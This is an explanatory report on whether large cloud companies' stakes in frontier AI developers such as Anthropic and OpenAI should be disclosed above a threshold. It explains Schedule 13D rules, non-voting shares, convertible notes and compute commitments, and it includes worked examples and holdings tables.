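# Should large cloud companies' stakes in frontier AI developers be reported above a threshold, as Schedule 13D requires for public companies?

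## What kinds of stake are at issue, and why would a regulator want to see them?

US securities law requires investors to file a Schedule 13D when they acquire more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares and may try to influence control of the company. They file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, and anyone can read it. In recent years the largest cloud computing companies have bought stakes in the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some of these stakes are very large, but they often carry no votes or are in companies whose shares do not trade on any exchange. The question is therefore whether a similar rule, with a threshold suited to such stakes, should require the cloud companies to report them.

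Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Hyperscalers run cloud data centers at the largest scale and rent out computing power to other businesses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this market, and *Unpacking the AI supply chain* puts their combined worldwide share at nearly three-quarters. The two groups overlap because Google and Amazon also sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, so a cloud company can own part of a developer it competes with.

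### Why money runs both ways

Training and running a frontier model takes enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and the data-center capacity to use them. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that training a then-current model cost close to $1 billion, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Few young companies have that much money, while the large cloud companies have both the money and the chips.

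The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the resulting deals in detail. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, wrote it after the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about three partnerships. In each, the cloud company invested in the developer, and the developer committed to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud. The staff call this circular spending. According to press reports they collected, by January 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, and Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

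The developer gets scarce chips, often at a discount, and the cloud company gets a large customer and a share in the developer's growth. One cloud company's internal list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance of a large commitment to buy its cloud services. Another judged that it risked little, since it could resell or use any data centers it built if the developer ran out of money. The documents suggested to the staff that several companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked, though at least one company had said publicly that it kept its investment decisions separate from its cloud contracts.

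Suppliers in many other industries also finance their customers, partly because they know them well. A cloud company, for example, can see how fast a developer's usage is growing, which an outside lender cannot. The AI deals stand out for their scale. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, examined investments by AI firms in other AI firms between 2021 and 2025 for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Deals between firms that also traded with each other made up 16.1% of the total by number but 46.4% by value. The measure is loose because it includes any pair of firms that did business at some point in those five years, whether or not one contract depended on the other, and counts the whole value of a funding round even if only one investor was also a trading partner. The BIS has also warned that companies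 often poorly disclose the terms of deals that combine stakes in AI labs with long-term computing purchases, as Quartz (2026) reported in June.

### Ways to hold a stake

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote on matters such as who sits on its board. Companies can issue several classes of share, such as a voting class and a non-voting class that has the same claim on profits but generally no vote.

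Suppose a developer called Larch has 100 million shares worth $1,000 each, or $100 billion in total. Founders, employees and investment funds own 80 million voting shares, and a cloud company called Tarn owns the other 20 million, which are non-voting. Tarn's 20% stake entitles it to $200 million of a $1 billion dividend, or $20 billion if someone buys Larch for $100 billion, but it has no vote when shareholders elect directors.

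Anthropic, for example, separates votes from claims on profits. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it offered shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with none. The two classes otherwise differ only in how they convert. Most holders of Class N are business partners, including Amazon and Google, which together own about 28% of the company. If a partner sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become voting shares, so the buyer gains votes that the partner did not have. Anthropic also has a single Class F share, held by a company that its co-founders organized, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits.

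A stake can also start as a convertible note, which is a loan that the lender can turn into shares on agreed terms. Suppose Tarn has also lent Larch $10 billion, with the right to convert at $400 a share. Conversion would create 25 million new shares, so Tarn would own 45 million out of 125 million, or 36%. This is its as-converted stake, the percentage it would have if it converted everything. Until it converts, Tarn is a creditor for that $10 billion, and a count of existing shares leaves the note out. Conversion may not add votes, because the new shares could be non-voting too.

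| How to measure Tarn's stake in Larch | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Share of the votes | 0% |
| Share of the existing stock | 20% |
| Share of the stock if Tarn converts its note | 36% |

Notes often come with limits on conversion. Amazon can convert its Anthropic notes only while its stake is no higher than 12%, and it chose not to waive this cap when Anthropic listed, according to *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The cap is a weaker limit than it looks because Amazon can waive it.

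Other rights come from contracts and need not depend on the size of the shareholding. A board seat gives an investor's nominee a vote on matters such as the budget, strategy and major corporate changes. A board observer may attend meetings and see the papers but does not vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When it gave up the seat, a company spokesperson said that it would still receive information from OpenAI.

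A consent right lets its holder block a stated decision, such as a sale of the company. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, routinely ask for such vetoes. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that the funds usually take board seats and buy preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack, often including a veto over significant corporate actions. If Tarn had such a right, it could block a sale of Larch even if it held no votes, but it could not force a sale. The FTC staff found weaker rights. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions.

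The last kind of tie is a compute commitment, a contract that binds a developer to buy a set amount of compute, often whether or not the developer uses it. It involves no ownership. Anthropic's commitment to Google runs from April 2026 to July 2033 and requires it to pay a minimum of roughly $121.3 billion "regardless of actual usage", as Lichtenberg quotes from its prospectus. If Larch owed Tarn $8 billion a year on such terms, every figure in the table would stay the same, but Larch would have a very large bill to pay to one supplier, and Tarn would have a strong interest in Larch staying solvent.

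### Public and private companies

Outsiders can learn much more about this when the developer is a public company than when it is private. A public company's shares trade on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them, so it must publish regular accounts, a description of its main risks and a list of its largest owners. A private company sells shares only to investors it chooses and generally does not have to publish any of this.

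To go public in the United States, a company submits a registration statement, which can start as a confidential draft, and the SEC reviews it before the company can sell the shares. When Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft, it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. It filed publicly in October 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI had also submitted a confidential draft by June, but Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it had not decided when to list.

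A listing can make the terms of a stake public, as it did for Amazon's notes in Anthropic. In June 2026, when Anthropic was still private, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the notes' conversion terms were undisclosed. By November, the prospectus had disclosed the 12% cap and the number of shares Amazon would own after a full conversion. Microsoft's position in OpenAI was even less clear. In January 2025, FTC staff wrote that they knew of no public disclosure of the nature of its ownership.

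### Reporting, approval and prohibition

Rules about stakes vary in strictness. Under a disclosure rule, Tarn may buy a stake of any size in Larch but must report it once it passes a threshold. Schedule 13D is a rule of this kind. Under an approval rule, Tarn must apply before buying and wait for a decision, and the authority can refuse or attach conditions. A prohibition bars some stakes outright. US law, for example, bars foreign investors from holding more than a quarter of the voting interest in a US airline.

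Disclosing something to a government agency does not mean the agency approves of it. The SEC reviews what a company tells investors, and a company may sell shares in a risky or oddly governed business as long as it describes the risks and the governance properly. People easily mistake disclosure for approval because an agency receives the papers in both cases, so the cover of Anthropic's registration statement carries a standard warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "approved or disapproved" of the shares.

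Disclosure rules also differ in who can read the filings. Anyone can read a Schedule 13D, including rivals and journalists, while a report to a regulator can stay confidential. Confidentiality protects trade secrets but leaves the public dependent on how the regulator uses the report. The FTC study fell in between, since the staff read the contracts and then published an account with many passages blacked out.

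### What the case for reporting depends on

A reporting threshold would burden the cloud companies much less than an approval rule or a ban, but it would not by itself change who owns what. It would be useful only if the stake gives its holder influence over the developer, that influence can change decisions the public cares about, and a regulator who sees the stake can act on what it learns. Later sections examine each of these claims.

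A stake without votes may not give its holder influence. Tarn might use its contracts to steer Larch, or it might just wait for the shares to rise. A supplier can also have leverage over a customer without owning any of it, so the size of a stake may be a poor guide to influence.

The decisions in question concern safety, model releases, and competition. On safety, the worry is that investors will press a developer to test less or launch sooner. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect Anthropic's listing to test its promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. These critics are concerned about the pressures on public companies generally, and showing that a cloud company with non-voting shares adds to them would take further evidence. On releases, there is already a concrete example. At least one of the partnerships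 that FTC staff examined effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. On competition, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the three large cloud companies invest in it, buy from it and sell its models while also competing with it. The FTC was interested in the same matters when it opened its study in January 2024, and asked in its orders how the investments affected product releases and board-level discussions, according to ITPro's *FTC announces probe into big name AI investments*.

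Whether a regulator could act on a report depends on its legal powers and on whether the report contains anything it doesn't already know. The FTC study can support either side of the argument over routine reporting. Press coverage and company announcements had left gaps in the staff's understanding of the partnerships, which supports requiring reports, but the agency filled many of those gaps with powers it already had. The study covered three partnerships and took a year from the first orders to the published report.

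## How does the Schedule 13D rule work?

Before 1968, an investor could quietly build up a large block of a US company's shares without having to disclose its plans for them. Shareholders who sold to it did not know that a takeover might be coming, so they could easily sell for too little. Senator Harrison A. Williams Jr. of New Jersey introduced a bill to require disclosure "when a person or group of persons seek to acquire a substantial block" of a company's shares, as the court quoted him in *Bath Industries, Inc. v. Blot*. The bill covered open-market purchases, private deals and cash tender offers, in which a bidder publicly offers to buy shares from all shareholders at a set price.

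The Williams Act, *Public Law 90-439* (1968), added section 13(d) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main law on trading in US shares. Anyone whose purchases took their holding above 10% of a class of shares had ten days to report who they were, where the money came from, how many shares they held and what contracts they had about the shares. If they wanted control, they also had to describe any plans to liquidate the company, sell its assets, merge it or make other major changes. Congress lowered the threshold to 5% in 1970.

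To apply the detailed rules in the SEC's *Regulation 13D-G*, an investor has to work out whether the rules cover its type of shares, whether it has enough power over them to count as their owner, whose holdings it must add to its own, and whether the total is more than 5% of the class. If it is, the investor then works out which form to file.

### Which shares count

The rule covers shares of a class that the company has registered under section 12 of the Exchange Act. A company must register a class of shares when it lists them on an exchange or, if it is unlisted, once it has enough assets and shareholders. Stakes in most private companies therefore trigger no report, however large. Rule 13d-1(i) also excludes non-voting securities.

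The 5% threshold applies separately to each registered class of voting shares. Suppose a company has 90 million shares in one such class and 10 million in another. Someone who buys 600,000 shares of the smaller class owns 0.6% of the company but 6% of that class, and must report. An investor who owns half of a different company through non-voting shares does not have to report.

Excluding non-voting shares made sense for a law about takeovers, because a bidder needs votes to replace the board. But it also means that non-voting shares don't trigger reporting, even if their holder influences the company in other ways.

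### Who counts as an owner

An investor can count as an owner of shares held in someone else's name. Rule 13d-3 (eCFR, *Determination of beneficial owner*) defines a beneficial owner as anyone who has or shares the power to vote a share or to sell it, or to direct someone else to do either. That power can come from a contract or an informal understanding.

Several people can therefore be beneficial owners of the same share. A pension fund might hire a manager to vote and sell its shares. The manager counts as a beneficial owner, and so does the fund if it can take those powers back within 60 days. SEC staff (2017) give this and many other examples in published interpretations, which they last updated in November 2026. In one, other shareholders agree to vote for an investor's candidates for director. If the agreement lets the investor direct those votes, the investor becomes a beneficial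 owner of their shares as well as its own.

The rule also counts shares that an investor has a right to acquire within 60 days, for example by exercising an option or converting a note. Otherwise an investor could hold notes instead of shares, avoid disclosure and convert just before an important vote. If the investor obtained the right in order to influence control of the company, the shares count immediately, even if the investor cannot acquire them for years. But a right does not count while it depends on a condition outside the investor's control, such as a registration statement taking effect.

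Some convertible securities have a cap that stops the holder from converting if that would raise its stake above 5%. The SEC staff say a cap keeps the shares above it out of the count only if it is binding. They look at whether anyone can waive the cap, whether a court would enforce it, whether it is in the company's governing documents and whether it also binds affiliates and later holders. A holder that can waive its own cap may still count as the owner of the shares above it.

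### When investors act together

The 1968 Act treats investors who act together as one person. Under Rule 13d-5, once investors agree to act together in acquiring, holding, voting or selling a company's shares, the group counts as the owner of all the shares its members own in that company. Otherwise, three funds that each own 2% of a company could hold 6% between them without having to report. Senator Williams wanted to close this loophole, which let "a syndicate, where no member owns more than 10 percent", avoid reporting (quoted in *GAF Corporation v. Milstein*, another ruling on vLex).

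In a 1970s case published on Justia, a court concluded that investors who had together passed 5% ownership of a company called GAC were a group and had filed their Schedule 13D too late. It also found the form misleading because the investors had written that they were buying only as an investment.

Whether like-minded investors count as a group depends on the facts. In the SEC staff's view, shareholders form a group if they jointly hire an adviser to persuade a company to change or drop a planned share offering. In November 2026 the staff said that negotiating a private share sale or an exchange of convertible notes together, using the same lawyer or lead investor, does not by itself make investors a group. This applies if each investor decides independently whether to take part and the agreements do not require them to act together on buying, holding, voting or selling the shares.

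### Who can use the short form

Anyone who comes to own more than 5% of a covered class must file a report, even if they don't want influence or passed the threshold by accident. In one of the SEC staff's examples, a customer tells a broker to stop at 4.9%, but the broker mistakenly buys more than 5%. The customer has to file even though they refuse to pay for the extra shares.

Schedule 13D is the default form, but three kinds of holder may file the shorter Schedule 13G instead. The choice of form usually depends on the investor's intent, but the size of the holding and when the investor acquired it can matter too.

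| Who may file Schedule 13G | Upper limit on holding | Must certify that it is not seeking to influence control? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed types of financial institution, such as banks, insurers, investment funds and investment advisers, that bought in the ordinary course of business | None | Yes |
| Other passive investors | Less than 20% of the class | Yes |
| Exempt investors, such as those who bought before the company registered the class | None | No |

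An ordinary operating company, such as a cloud company, is not on the list of institutions, so if it buys a large block of voting shares in a company that is already public, it can file the short form only as a passive investor. Once it reaches 20%, it must file Schedule 13D, even if it does not want to influence the company.

Section 13(d) requires a Schedule 13D from someone who acquires shares of a registered class. An investor who bought all its shares before registration therefore files the shorter Schedule 13G after the listing, and it doesn't have to certify that it is passive. The SEC staff give the example of a group that held more than 5% of a private company in order to influence control, and that properly filed Schedule 13G once the company registered its shares.

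Such an investor can keep using the short form as long as it acquires no more than 2% of the class in any 12 months, a period that can include time before the company registered its shares. If it acquires more, it must file Schedule 13D unless it qualifies as an institution or a passive investor. Exempt investors also include someone whose stake rises above 5% only because the company bought back other people's shares, provided they took no part in that decision.

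An institution or passive investor that decides to seek influence has five business days to switch to Schedule 13D. Under Rule 13d-1, it may not vote its shares or buy more from the time its purpose changes until ten days after it files. The same restriction applies to a passive investor whose stake reaches 20%, but not to an investor that files Schedule 13D from the start.

### When pressure on management becomes influence over control

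The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) defines control as the power, directly or indirectly, to steer a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or something else. In principle, a supplier could have control if its contract let it dictate a customer's policies. But the definition only helps to decide which form an investor files after it has passed 5% of a voting class, so a supply contract cannot trigger a report on its own.

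Even an investor without control cannot use the short form, Schedule 13G, if it holds the shares with the purpose or effect of influencing control. Calling for the sale of the company or backing rival candidates for its board, for example, would clearly disqualify the investor. Officers and directors can rarely certify that they are passive, because their positions let them influence management and policy whatever they intend.

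It is harder to say when a large shareholder who wants a change of policy can no longer use the short form. SEC staff published guidance on this on February 11, 2025. Suppose a fund owns 7% of a company and dislikes its executive pay plan. The fund can tell managers so, and explain that its views may affect how it votes, and still use the short form. But it may lose the short form if it says or implies that it will vote against the company's board candidates unless the plan changes. It may also lose the short form if it uses its vote to demand specific action on a social, environmental or political policy.

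The guidance mattered most to large asset managers, which often own more than 5% of many companies and rely on the short form to keep the paperwork manageable. A manager that could no longer use the short form would have to file a long one, keep it up to date within days and stop voting for a time, possibly when a vote it cared about was due. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact* (2026), wrote that the guidance caused confusion and that investors pulled back from talking with companies, at least temporarily, while working out what it meant. A disclosure rule can therefore discourage the behavior it requires investors to disclose, without prohibiting it.

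On September 2, 2026, SEC staff said that an investor does not lose the short form merely because it accepts a company's invitation to discuss a vote or asks the company to clarify something in its filings. It can also tell someone seeking shareholders' votes, such as an activist, how its views could affect its own vote. In each case the staff considered only the conversation, so an investor that also applied pressure could still lose the short form.

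### What Schedule 13D asks

The form has seven items. In Item 1, the investor names the company and the class of shares. In Item 2, the investor identifies itself and discloses any criminal convictions in the past five years, other than minor ones such as traffic violations, and any court or agency orders over breaches of securities law. If the investor is a corporation, it must also give this information for its directors and executive officers, and for anyone who controls it.

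Under Item 3, the investor must disclose how much it paid and where the money came from. If it borrowed any of the money, or raised it specially to buy, hold or vote the shares, it must describe the transaction and name the other parties. The main exception is that an investor with an ordinary bank loan can ask the SEC to keep the bank's name private. In July 2026, SEC staff applied this item to funds set up to buy shares in one chosen company and campaign for changes there. Such a fund must name its backers if they know the target in advance, which makes it harder for them to conceal their identities by investing through a newly created company.

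Item 4 asks why the investor bought the shares. It must describe any plans that could lead to:

- buying or selling more of the company's securities
- a merger, reorganization or liquidation
- a sale of a large part of the company's assets
- a change in the board or management
- a material change to its dividend policy, capital, business or structure
- a change to its charter or bylaws that could make it harder for anyone to gain control
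- the removal of its shares from an exchange or from registration

Many investors would prefer to write that they have no current plans but may make some later. The SEC staff accept this statement only while it is true. In their example, a 6% shareholder decides to take a company private and hires an investment bank to work out the terms. The shareholder must amend its form, even though it has not yet contacted management, because it now has a specific plan.

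In Item 5, the investor must give the number and percentage of shares it owns, including any it has a right to acquire, and say which of these it can vote or sell alone and which it can vote or sell only jointly with others. It must also list the date and price of each trade it made in the past 60 days.

Item 6 requires filers to disclose contracts, arrangements, understandings and relationships concerning the company's securities. These include voting agreements, options, loans, profit-sharing deals and limits on selling. According to the SEC staff, "securities of the issuer" here covers all of the company's securities, including debt and non-voting shares. An investor that files because of its voting shares must therefore also disclose agreements about its convertible notes and non-voting shares. A compute commitment would normally fall outside Item 6 because it doesn't concern securities,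 unless it included something like an option for the supplier to buy shares.

Item 7 requires the investor to attach copies of written agreements on the main matters in Items 3, 4 and 6, such as borrowing to buy the shares, acquiring control, and transferring or voting shares. The investor signs to confirm that the form is true, and intentional misstatements are a federal crime.

Schedule 13G requires much less disclosure. The investor must identify itself and report the size of its stake and its power to vote or sell the shares, but not its funding, plans or contracts. An early investor that files only this short form can therefore report a very large voting stake and leave out its agreements with the company.

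### Deadlines before and after the 2023 amendments

The ten-day deadline from 1968 lasted for more than half a century. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, gave the SEC power to shorten it. In 2022 the SEC proposed five calendar days, arguing that the delay left other investors trading at prices that did not reflect important information. In 2023 it adopted five business days and shortened most of the other deadlines too.

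| Filing | Before the amendments | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Schedule 13D | 10 days after passing 5% | 5 business days after passing 5% |
| Update to Schedule 13D after a material change | "Promptly" | 2 business days |
| First Schedule 13G, passive investor | 10 days after passing 5% | 5 business days after passing 5% |
| First Schedule 13G, institution or exempt investor | 45 days after the end of the year | 45 days after the end of the quarter |
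| First Schedule 13G, institution above 10% | 10 days after the end of the month | 5 business days after the end of the month |
| Regular update to Schedule 13G | 45 days after the end of the year, for any change | 45 days after the end of the quarter, for a material change |
| Extra update when a passive investor passes 10%, or later moves by more than 5% of the class | "Promptly" | 2 business days |

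The new Schedule 13D deadlines took effect in February 2024. The Schedule 13G deadlines followed on September 30, 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. Since December 18, 2024, investors have also had to file either form in a machine-readable format, which makes it easier to collect and compare holdings across companies.

Under eCFR's *Filing of amendments to Schedules 13D or 13G*, a purchase or sale of 1% or more of the class always counts as a material change to a Schedule 13D, and a smaller one may count depending on the circumstances. An investor on Schedule 13D that sells 1% of a company on July 1 must report the sale within two business days, while an early investor on Schedule 13G has until mid-November to report the same sale.

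As of July 17, 2026, eCFR listed November 2023 as the last time the SEC amended its rule on who counts as a beneficial owner. The changes in 2026 came in staff interpretations, published in July, September and November. *SEC releases new interpretations on activism and proxy disclosures* (Governance Intelligence, 2026), published when the first batch appeared, explains that such documents show how staff apply existing law and are not legally binding. An investor that follows them can expect the staff to agree with it, but a court could read the rule differently.

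### Bets on a share price without owning the shares

An investor can profit from a rise in a share price without buying any shares. In a total return swap, a bank pays the investor any gains and dividends on a set number of shares, and the investor pays the bank any losses plus a fee. If the swap settles only in cash, the investor never receives the shares. But the bank will often buy the same number of shares to protect itself, and the investor may hope that the bank will vote them as the investor would like or sell them to the investor later.

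In 2022 the SEC proposed to treat certain holders of cash-settled derivatives, other than swaps, as beneficial owners of the shares. These derivatives are contracts that pay out according to a share's price. The SEC dropped the proposal the following year and instead explained how the existing definition could already apply to such holders. It also amended Item 6 to make clear that anyone who files a Schedule 13D must disclose derivatives based on the company's shares, including cash-settled swaps. The earlier version of Item 6, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), listed options and other arrangements but did not mention swaps or cash-settled contracts.

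SEC staff said on July 9, 2026 that an investor with an ordinary cash-settled total return swap does not own the shares behind it, including any that the bank on the other side of the swap has bought to protect itself, because the swap gives the investor no power to vote, sell or acquire them. The investor may count as an owner if it uses the swap to tell the bank how to vote the shares, or arranges in advance to buy them from the bank. Rule 13d-3 also treats someone as an owner if they use an arrangement to avoid formal ownership as part of a scheme to evade reporting. For swaps, the staff ask whether the investor knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the swap would falsely make its interest look purely financial.

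An investor could therefore use swaps to gain a financial interest equal to 15% of a company without filing anything. If it also bought 6% of the voting shares and filed a Schedule 13D, it would have to disclose the swaps on the form. Similarly, non-voting shares do not count toward the threshold, but they can appear on a form that the investor has to file for another reason.

### A worked example

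Suppose Larch, the invented AI developer in the earlier example, registers its 80 million voting shares and lists them on an exchange in March. Its investor Tarn still has 20 million non-voting shares and the $10 billion note, which it can convert at any time into 25 million new shares. This time the new shares would be voting shares. Tarn made the loan two years before the listing, and Tarn isn't a bank or any other institution on the SEC's list.

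Tarn's 20 million non-voting shares do not count. The 25 million shares it could get from the note do, because it can convert within 60 days. To work out the percentage, Tarn adds the new shares both to its own holding and to the total:

25 million ÷ (80 million + 25 million) = 23.8%

Tarn's stake is well above 5%, but it acquired the note before Larch registered the class, so it files Schedule 13G. The filing is due on May 15, 45 days after the end of March. Tarn does not have to certify that it is passive.

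Only Tarn adds the 25 million unissued shares to the total when calculating its percentage. An investment fund with 4.4 million voting shares divides them by 80 million, which gives 5.5%, so it must report. If it could divide by 105 million, its stake would be 4.2% and it would not have to report.

On a Monday in August, Tarn buys 3 million voting shares from other shareholders, bringing its stake to 28 million of 105 million shares, or 26.7%. The purchase is more than 2% of the class, so Tarn can no longer rely on having invested early. It has also passed the 20% limit for passive investors. It must file Schedule 13D by the following Monday, even if it only wants a good return. The old ten-day deadline would have fallen three days later, on Thursday.

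The form would show how Tarn paid for the 3 million shares and any plans it had for Larch. It would also describe the note and any agreements about Tarn's non-voting shares. It would not normally describe Larch's contract to buy $8 billion of computing power a year from Tarn.

The outcome depends heavily on the terms of the note:

| Tarn's position after the August purchase | Calculation | Share of the voting class | Report due |
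| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can convert the note into voting shares now | 28 ÷ 105 million | 26.7% | Schedule 13D |
| Can convert the note into voting shares, but not for another year | 3 ÷ 80 million | 3.75% | None, unless Tarn acquired the note to influence control |
| Can convert the note only into non-voting shares | 3 ÷ 80 million | 3.75% | None |

Tarn's as-converted stake is 38.4% in all three cases, because it would own 48 million of Larch's 125 million shares if it converted the whole note.

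## Who holds what in the frontier developers, and would Schedule 13D apply?

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, worth more than $300 billion at the price of its November 2026 listing. Neither has to report its stake on Schedule 13D, because their shares carry no votes. Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI and does not have to report its stake either, because OpenAI is still private.

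The Anthropic figures below come from its final prospectus of November 19, 2026, which gives the actual price and share numbers. The OpenAI figures are older and less precise.

| Developer | Holder | Stake | How it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6%, no votes (23.6% if it converted all its notes) | Prospectus; before that, estimates from Amazon's accounts |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4%, no votes | Court papers (about 14%), then the prospectus |
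| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 12.6%, plus one share with 50.1% of the general vote | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No claim on profits; elects four of seven directors | Anthropic's announcements, then the prospectus |
| Anthropic | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, TSMC Partners | 1.5% between them from the November private sale, no votes | Prospectus |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% as converted | Company announcements, October 2025 |
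| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26%; appoints the board | OpenAI's announcement, October 2025 |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 13% | SoftBank's announcement, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | About 6% if it invests all it has promised | Estimate from OpenAI's announcement, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 4% | Estimate from the same announcement |
| xAI | SpaceX | 100% | Company announcement, February 2026 |

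*Anthropic, Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), gives the exact share counts from Anthropic's prospectus. Amazon had 1,936 million of 13,220 million shares, and Google had 1,775 million, before the banks that managed the sale used their option to buy another 147 million. That purchase diluted Amazon's stake to about 14.5% and Google's to about 13.3%. By Lichtenberg's figures, Amazon has paid about $18 billion for its stake and Google about $33 billion.

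Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies at the offering price of $83 a share. Google and the chip designer Nvidia bought $10 billion each. AMD bought $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, $500 million. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

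Some of that money had been promised earlier. Google had already agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing if Anthropic met certain conditions, and Zinner notes that Google's purchase used up half of this. AMD's purchase also counted toward an earlier promise, to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic took delivery of AMD's chips.

The seven buyers' new shares come to 2.4% of Anthropic, and apart from Google, none of the buyers has a stake near 5%. But a company with a small shareholding can have a much larger financial tie to the developer. Broadcom bought less than 0.1% of Anthropic in the sale, but it has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on chips, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

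### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's Class A shares trade on the Nasdaq. Amazon, Google and the other suppliers hold Class N shares, which carry no votes. Anthropic also has three classes of stock that carry votes but no claim on profits.

One of these is the single Class F share, with which the seven co-founders cast 50.1% of the general vote. They also own about 12.6% of the company through Class A shares, less than either Amazon or Google owns, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) points out. Together, these holdings give them close to 60% of the general vote.

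Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they can keep control because the Class F share retains its votes even if they give away almost all their equity. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the founders remain in the company that holds it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A holders.

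Only three of Anthropic's seven directors are elected in the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four through the single Class T share, which has no expiration date. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and help it balance profit against its public mission. One of the trust's five seats was vacant at the time of the listing. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote.

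Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders and carry votes only on certain limited matters. These votes give employees some check on the trust, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay.

Amazon and Google therefore have no say in choosing any of the seven directors. But Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally requires a company to get a class's approval before changing its charter in a way that harms that class's rights. Amazon and Google own most of the Class N shares that the prospectus accounts for, so together they could probably block a change that harms Class N's rights. They could not use this vote to replace a director or decide when a model is released.

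### How a 12% cap allows a 14.6% stake

Amazon made part of its investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which it bought in 2023 and 2024. They convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon lent $6.2 billion through the notes and can convert them into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $153 billion at the listing price of $83 a share.

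When Anthropic listed, Amazon converted enough of the notes to get 293 million shares. The rest would bring another 1,548 million. As with Tarn's note, the new shares count in both parts of the fraction:

Now: 1,936 ÷ 13,220 = 14.6%

After full conversion: (1,936 + 1,548) ÷ (13,220 + 1,548) = 23.6%

Someone who forgot to add the new shares to the total would get 26.4%.

The 12% cap stops Amazon from converting all its remaining notes today. Amazon already owns 14.6%, but most of its shares did not come from the notes. It received 1,644 million shares when its preferred stock turned into Class N at the listing, and these alone are 12.4% of the 13,220 million shares. If the cap were calculated on that total, Amazon could not have converted any notes.

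The cap must therefore use a larger total or leave out some of Amazon's shares. A larger total is likelier. Amazon's 1,936 million shares are 12% of about 16,100 million, and the total would reach that figure if it included some of the shares that the developer has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind employees' stock options. Including every further share in the prospectus brings the total to about 18,100 million, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

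| Which shares the total includes | Total (millions) | Amazon's shares (millions) | Amazon's stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares in issue, without the 847 million in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | 12,373 | 1,936 | 15.7% |
| All shares in issue after the listing | 13,220 | 1,936 | 14.6% |
| The same, plus the banks' 147 million extra shares | 13,367 | 1,936 | 14.5% |
| All shares in issue after the listing, plus Amazon's remaining notes | 14,767 | 3,484 | 23.6% |
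| Every share the prospectus lists as issued or promised | 18,138 | 3,484 | 19.2% |

Each row gives a defensible figure for Amazon's share of Anthropic. With a reporting threshold of 15% or 20%, whether Amazon had to report would depend on which total was used.

The remaining notes convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Room opens when Anthropic issues shares to others or when Amazon sells some of its shares. Amazon could therefore sell shares, replace them by converting notes and keep roughly the same stake. Anthropic repays in cash any notes still unconverted at maturity.

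Google's stake is also capped, at 14.99%. If its $10 billion purchase had taken it past that limit, it would have received fewer shares and a note for the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Such caps limit only how much of the company an investor owns, since the investor has no votes whatever the size of its stake.

### What outsiders knew before the listing

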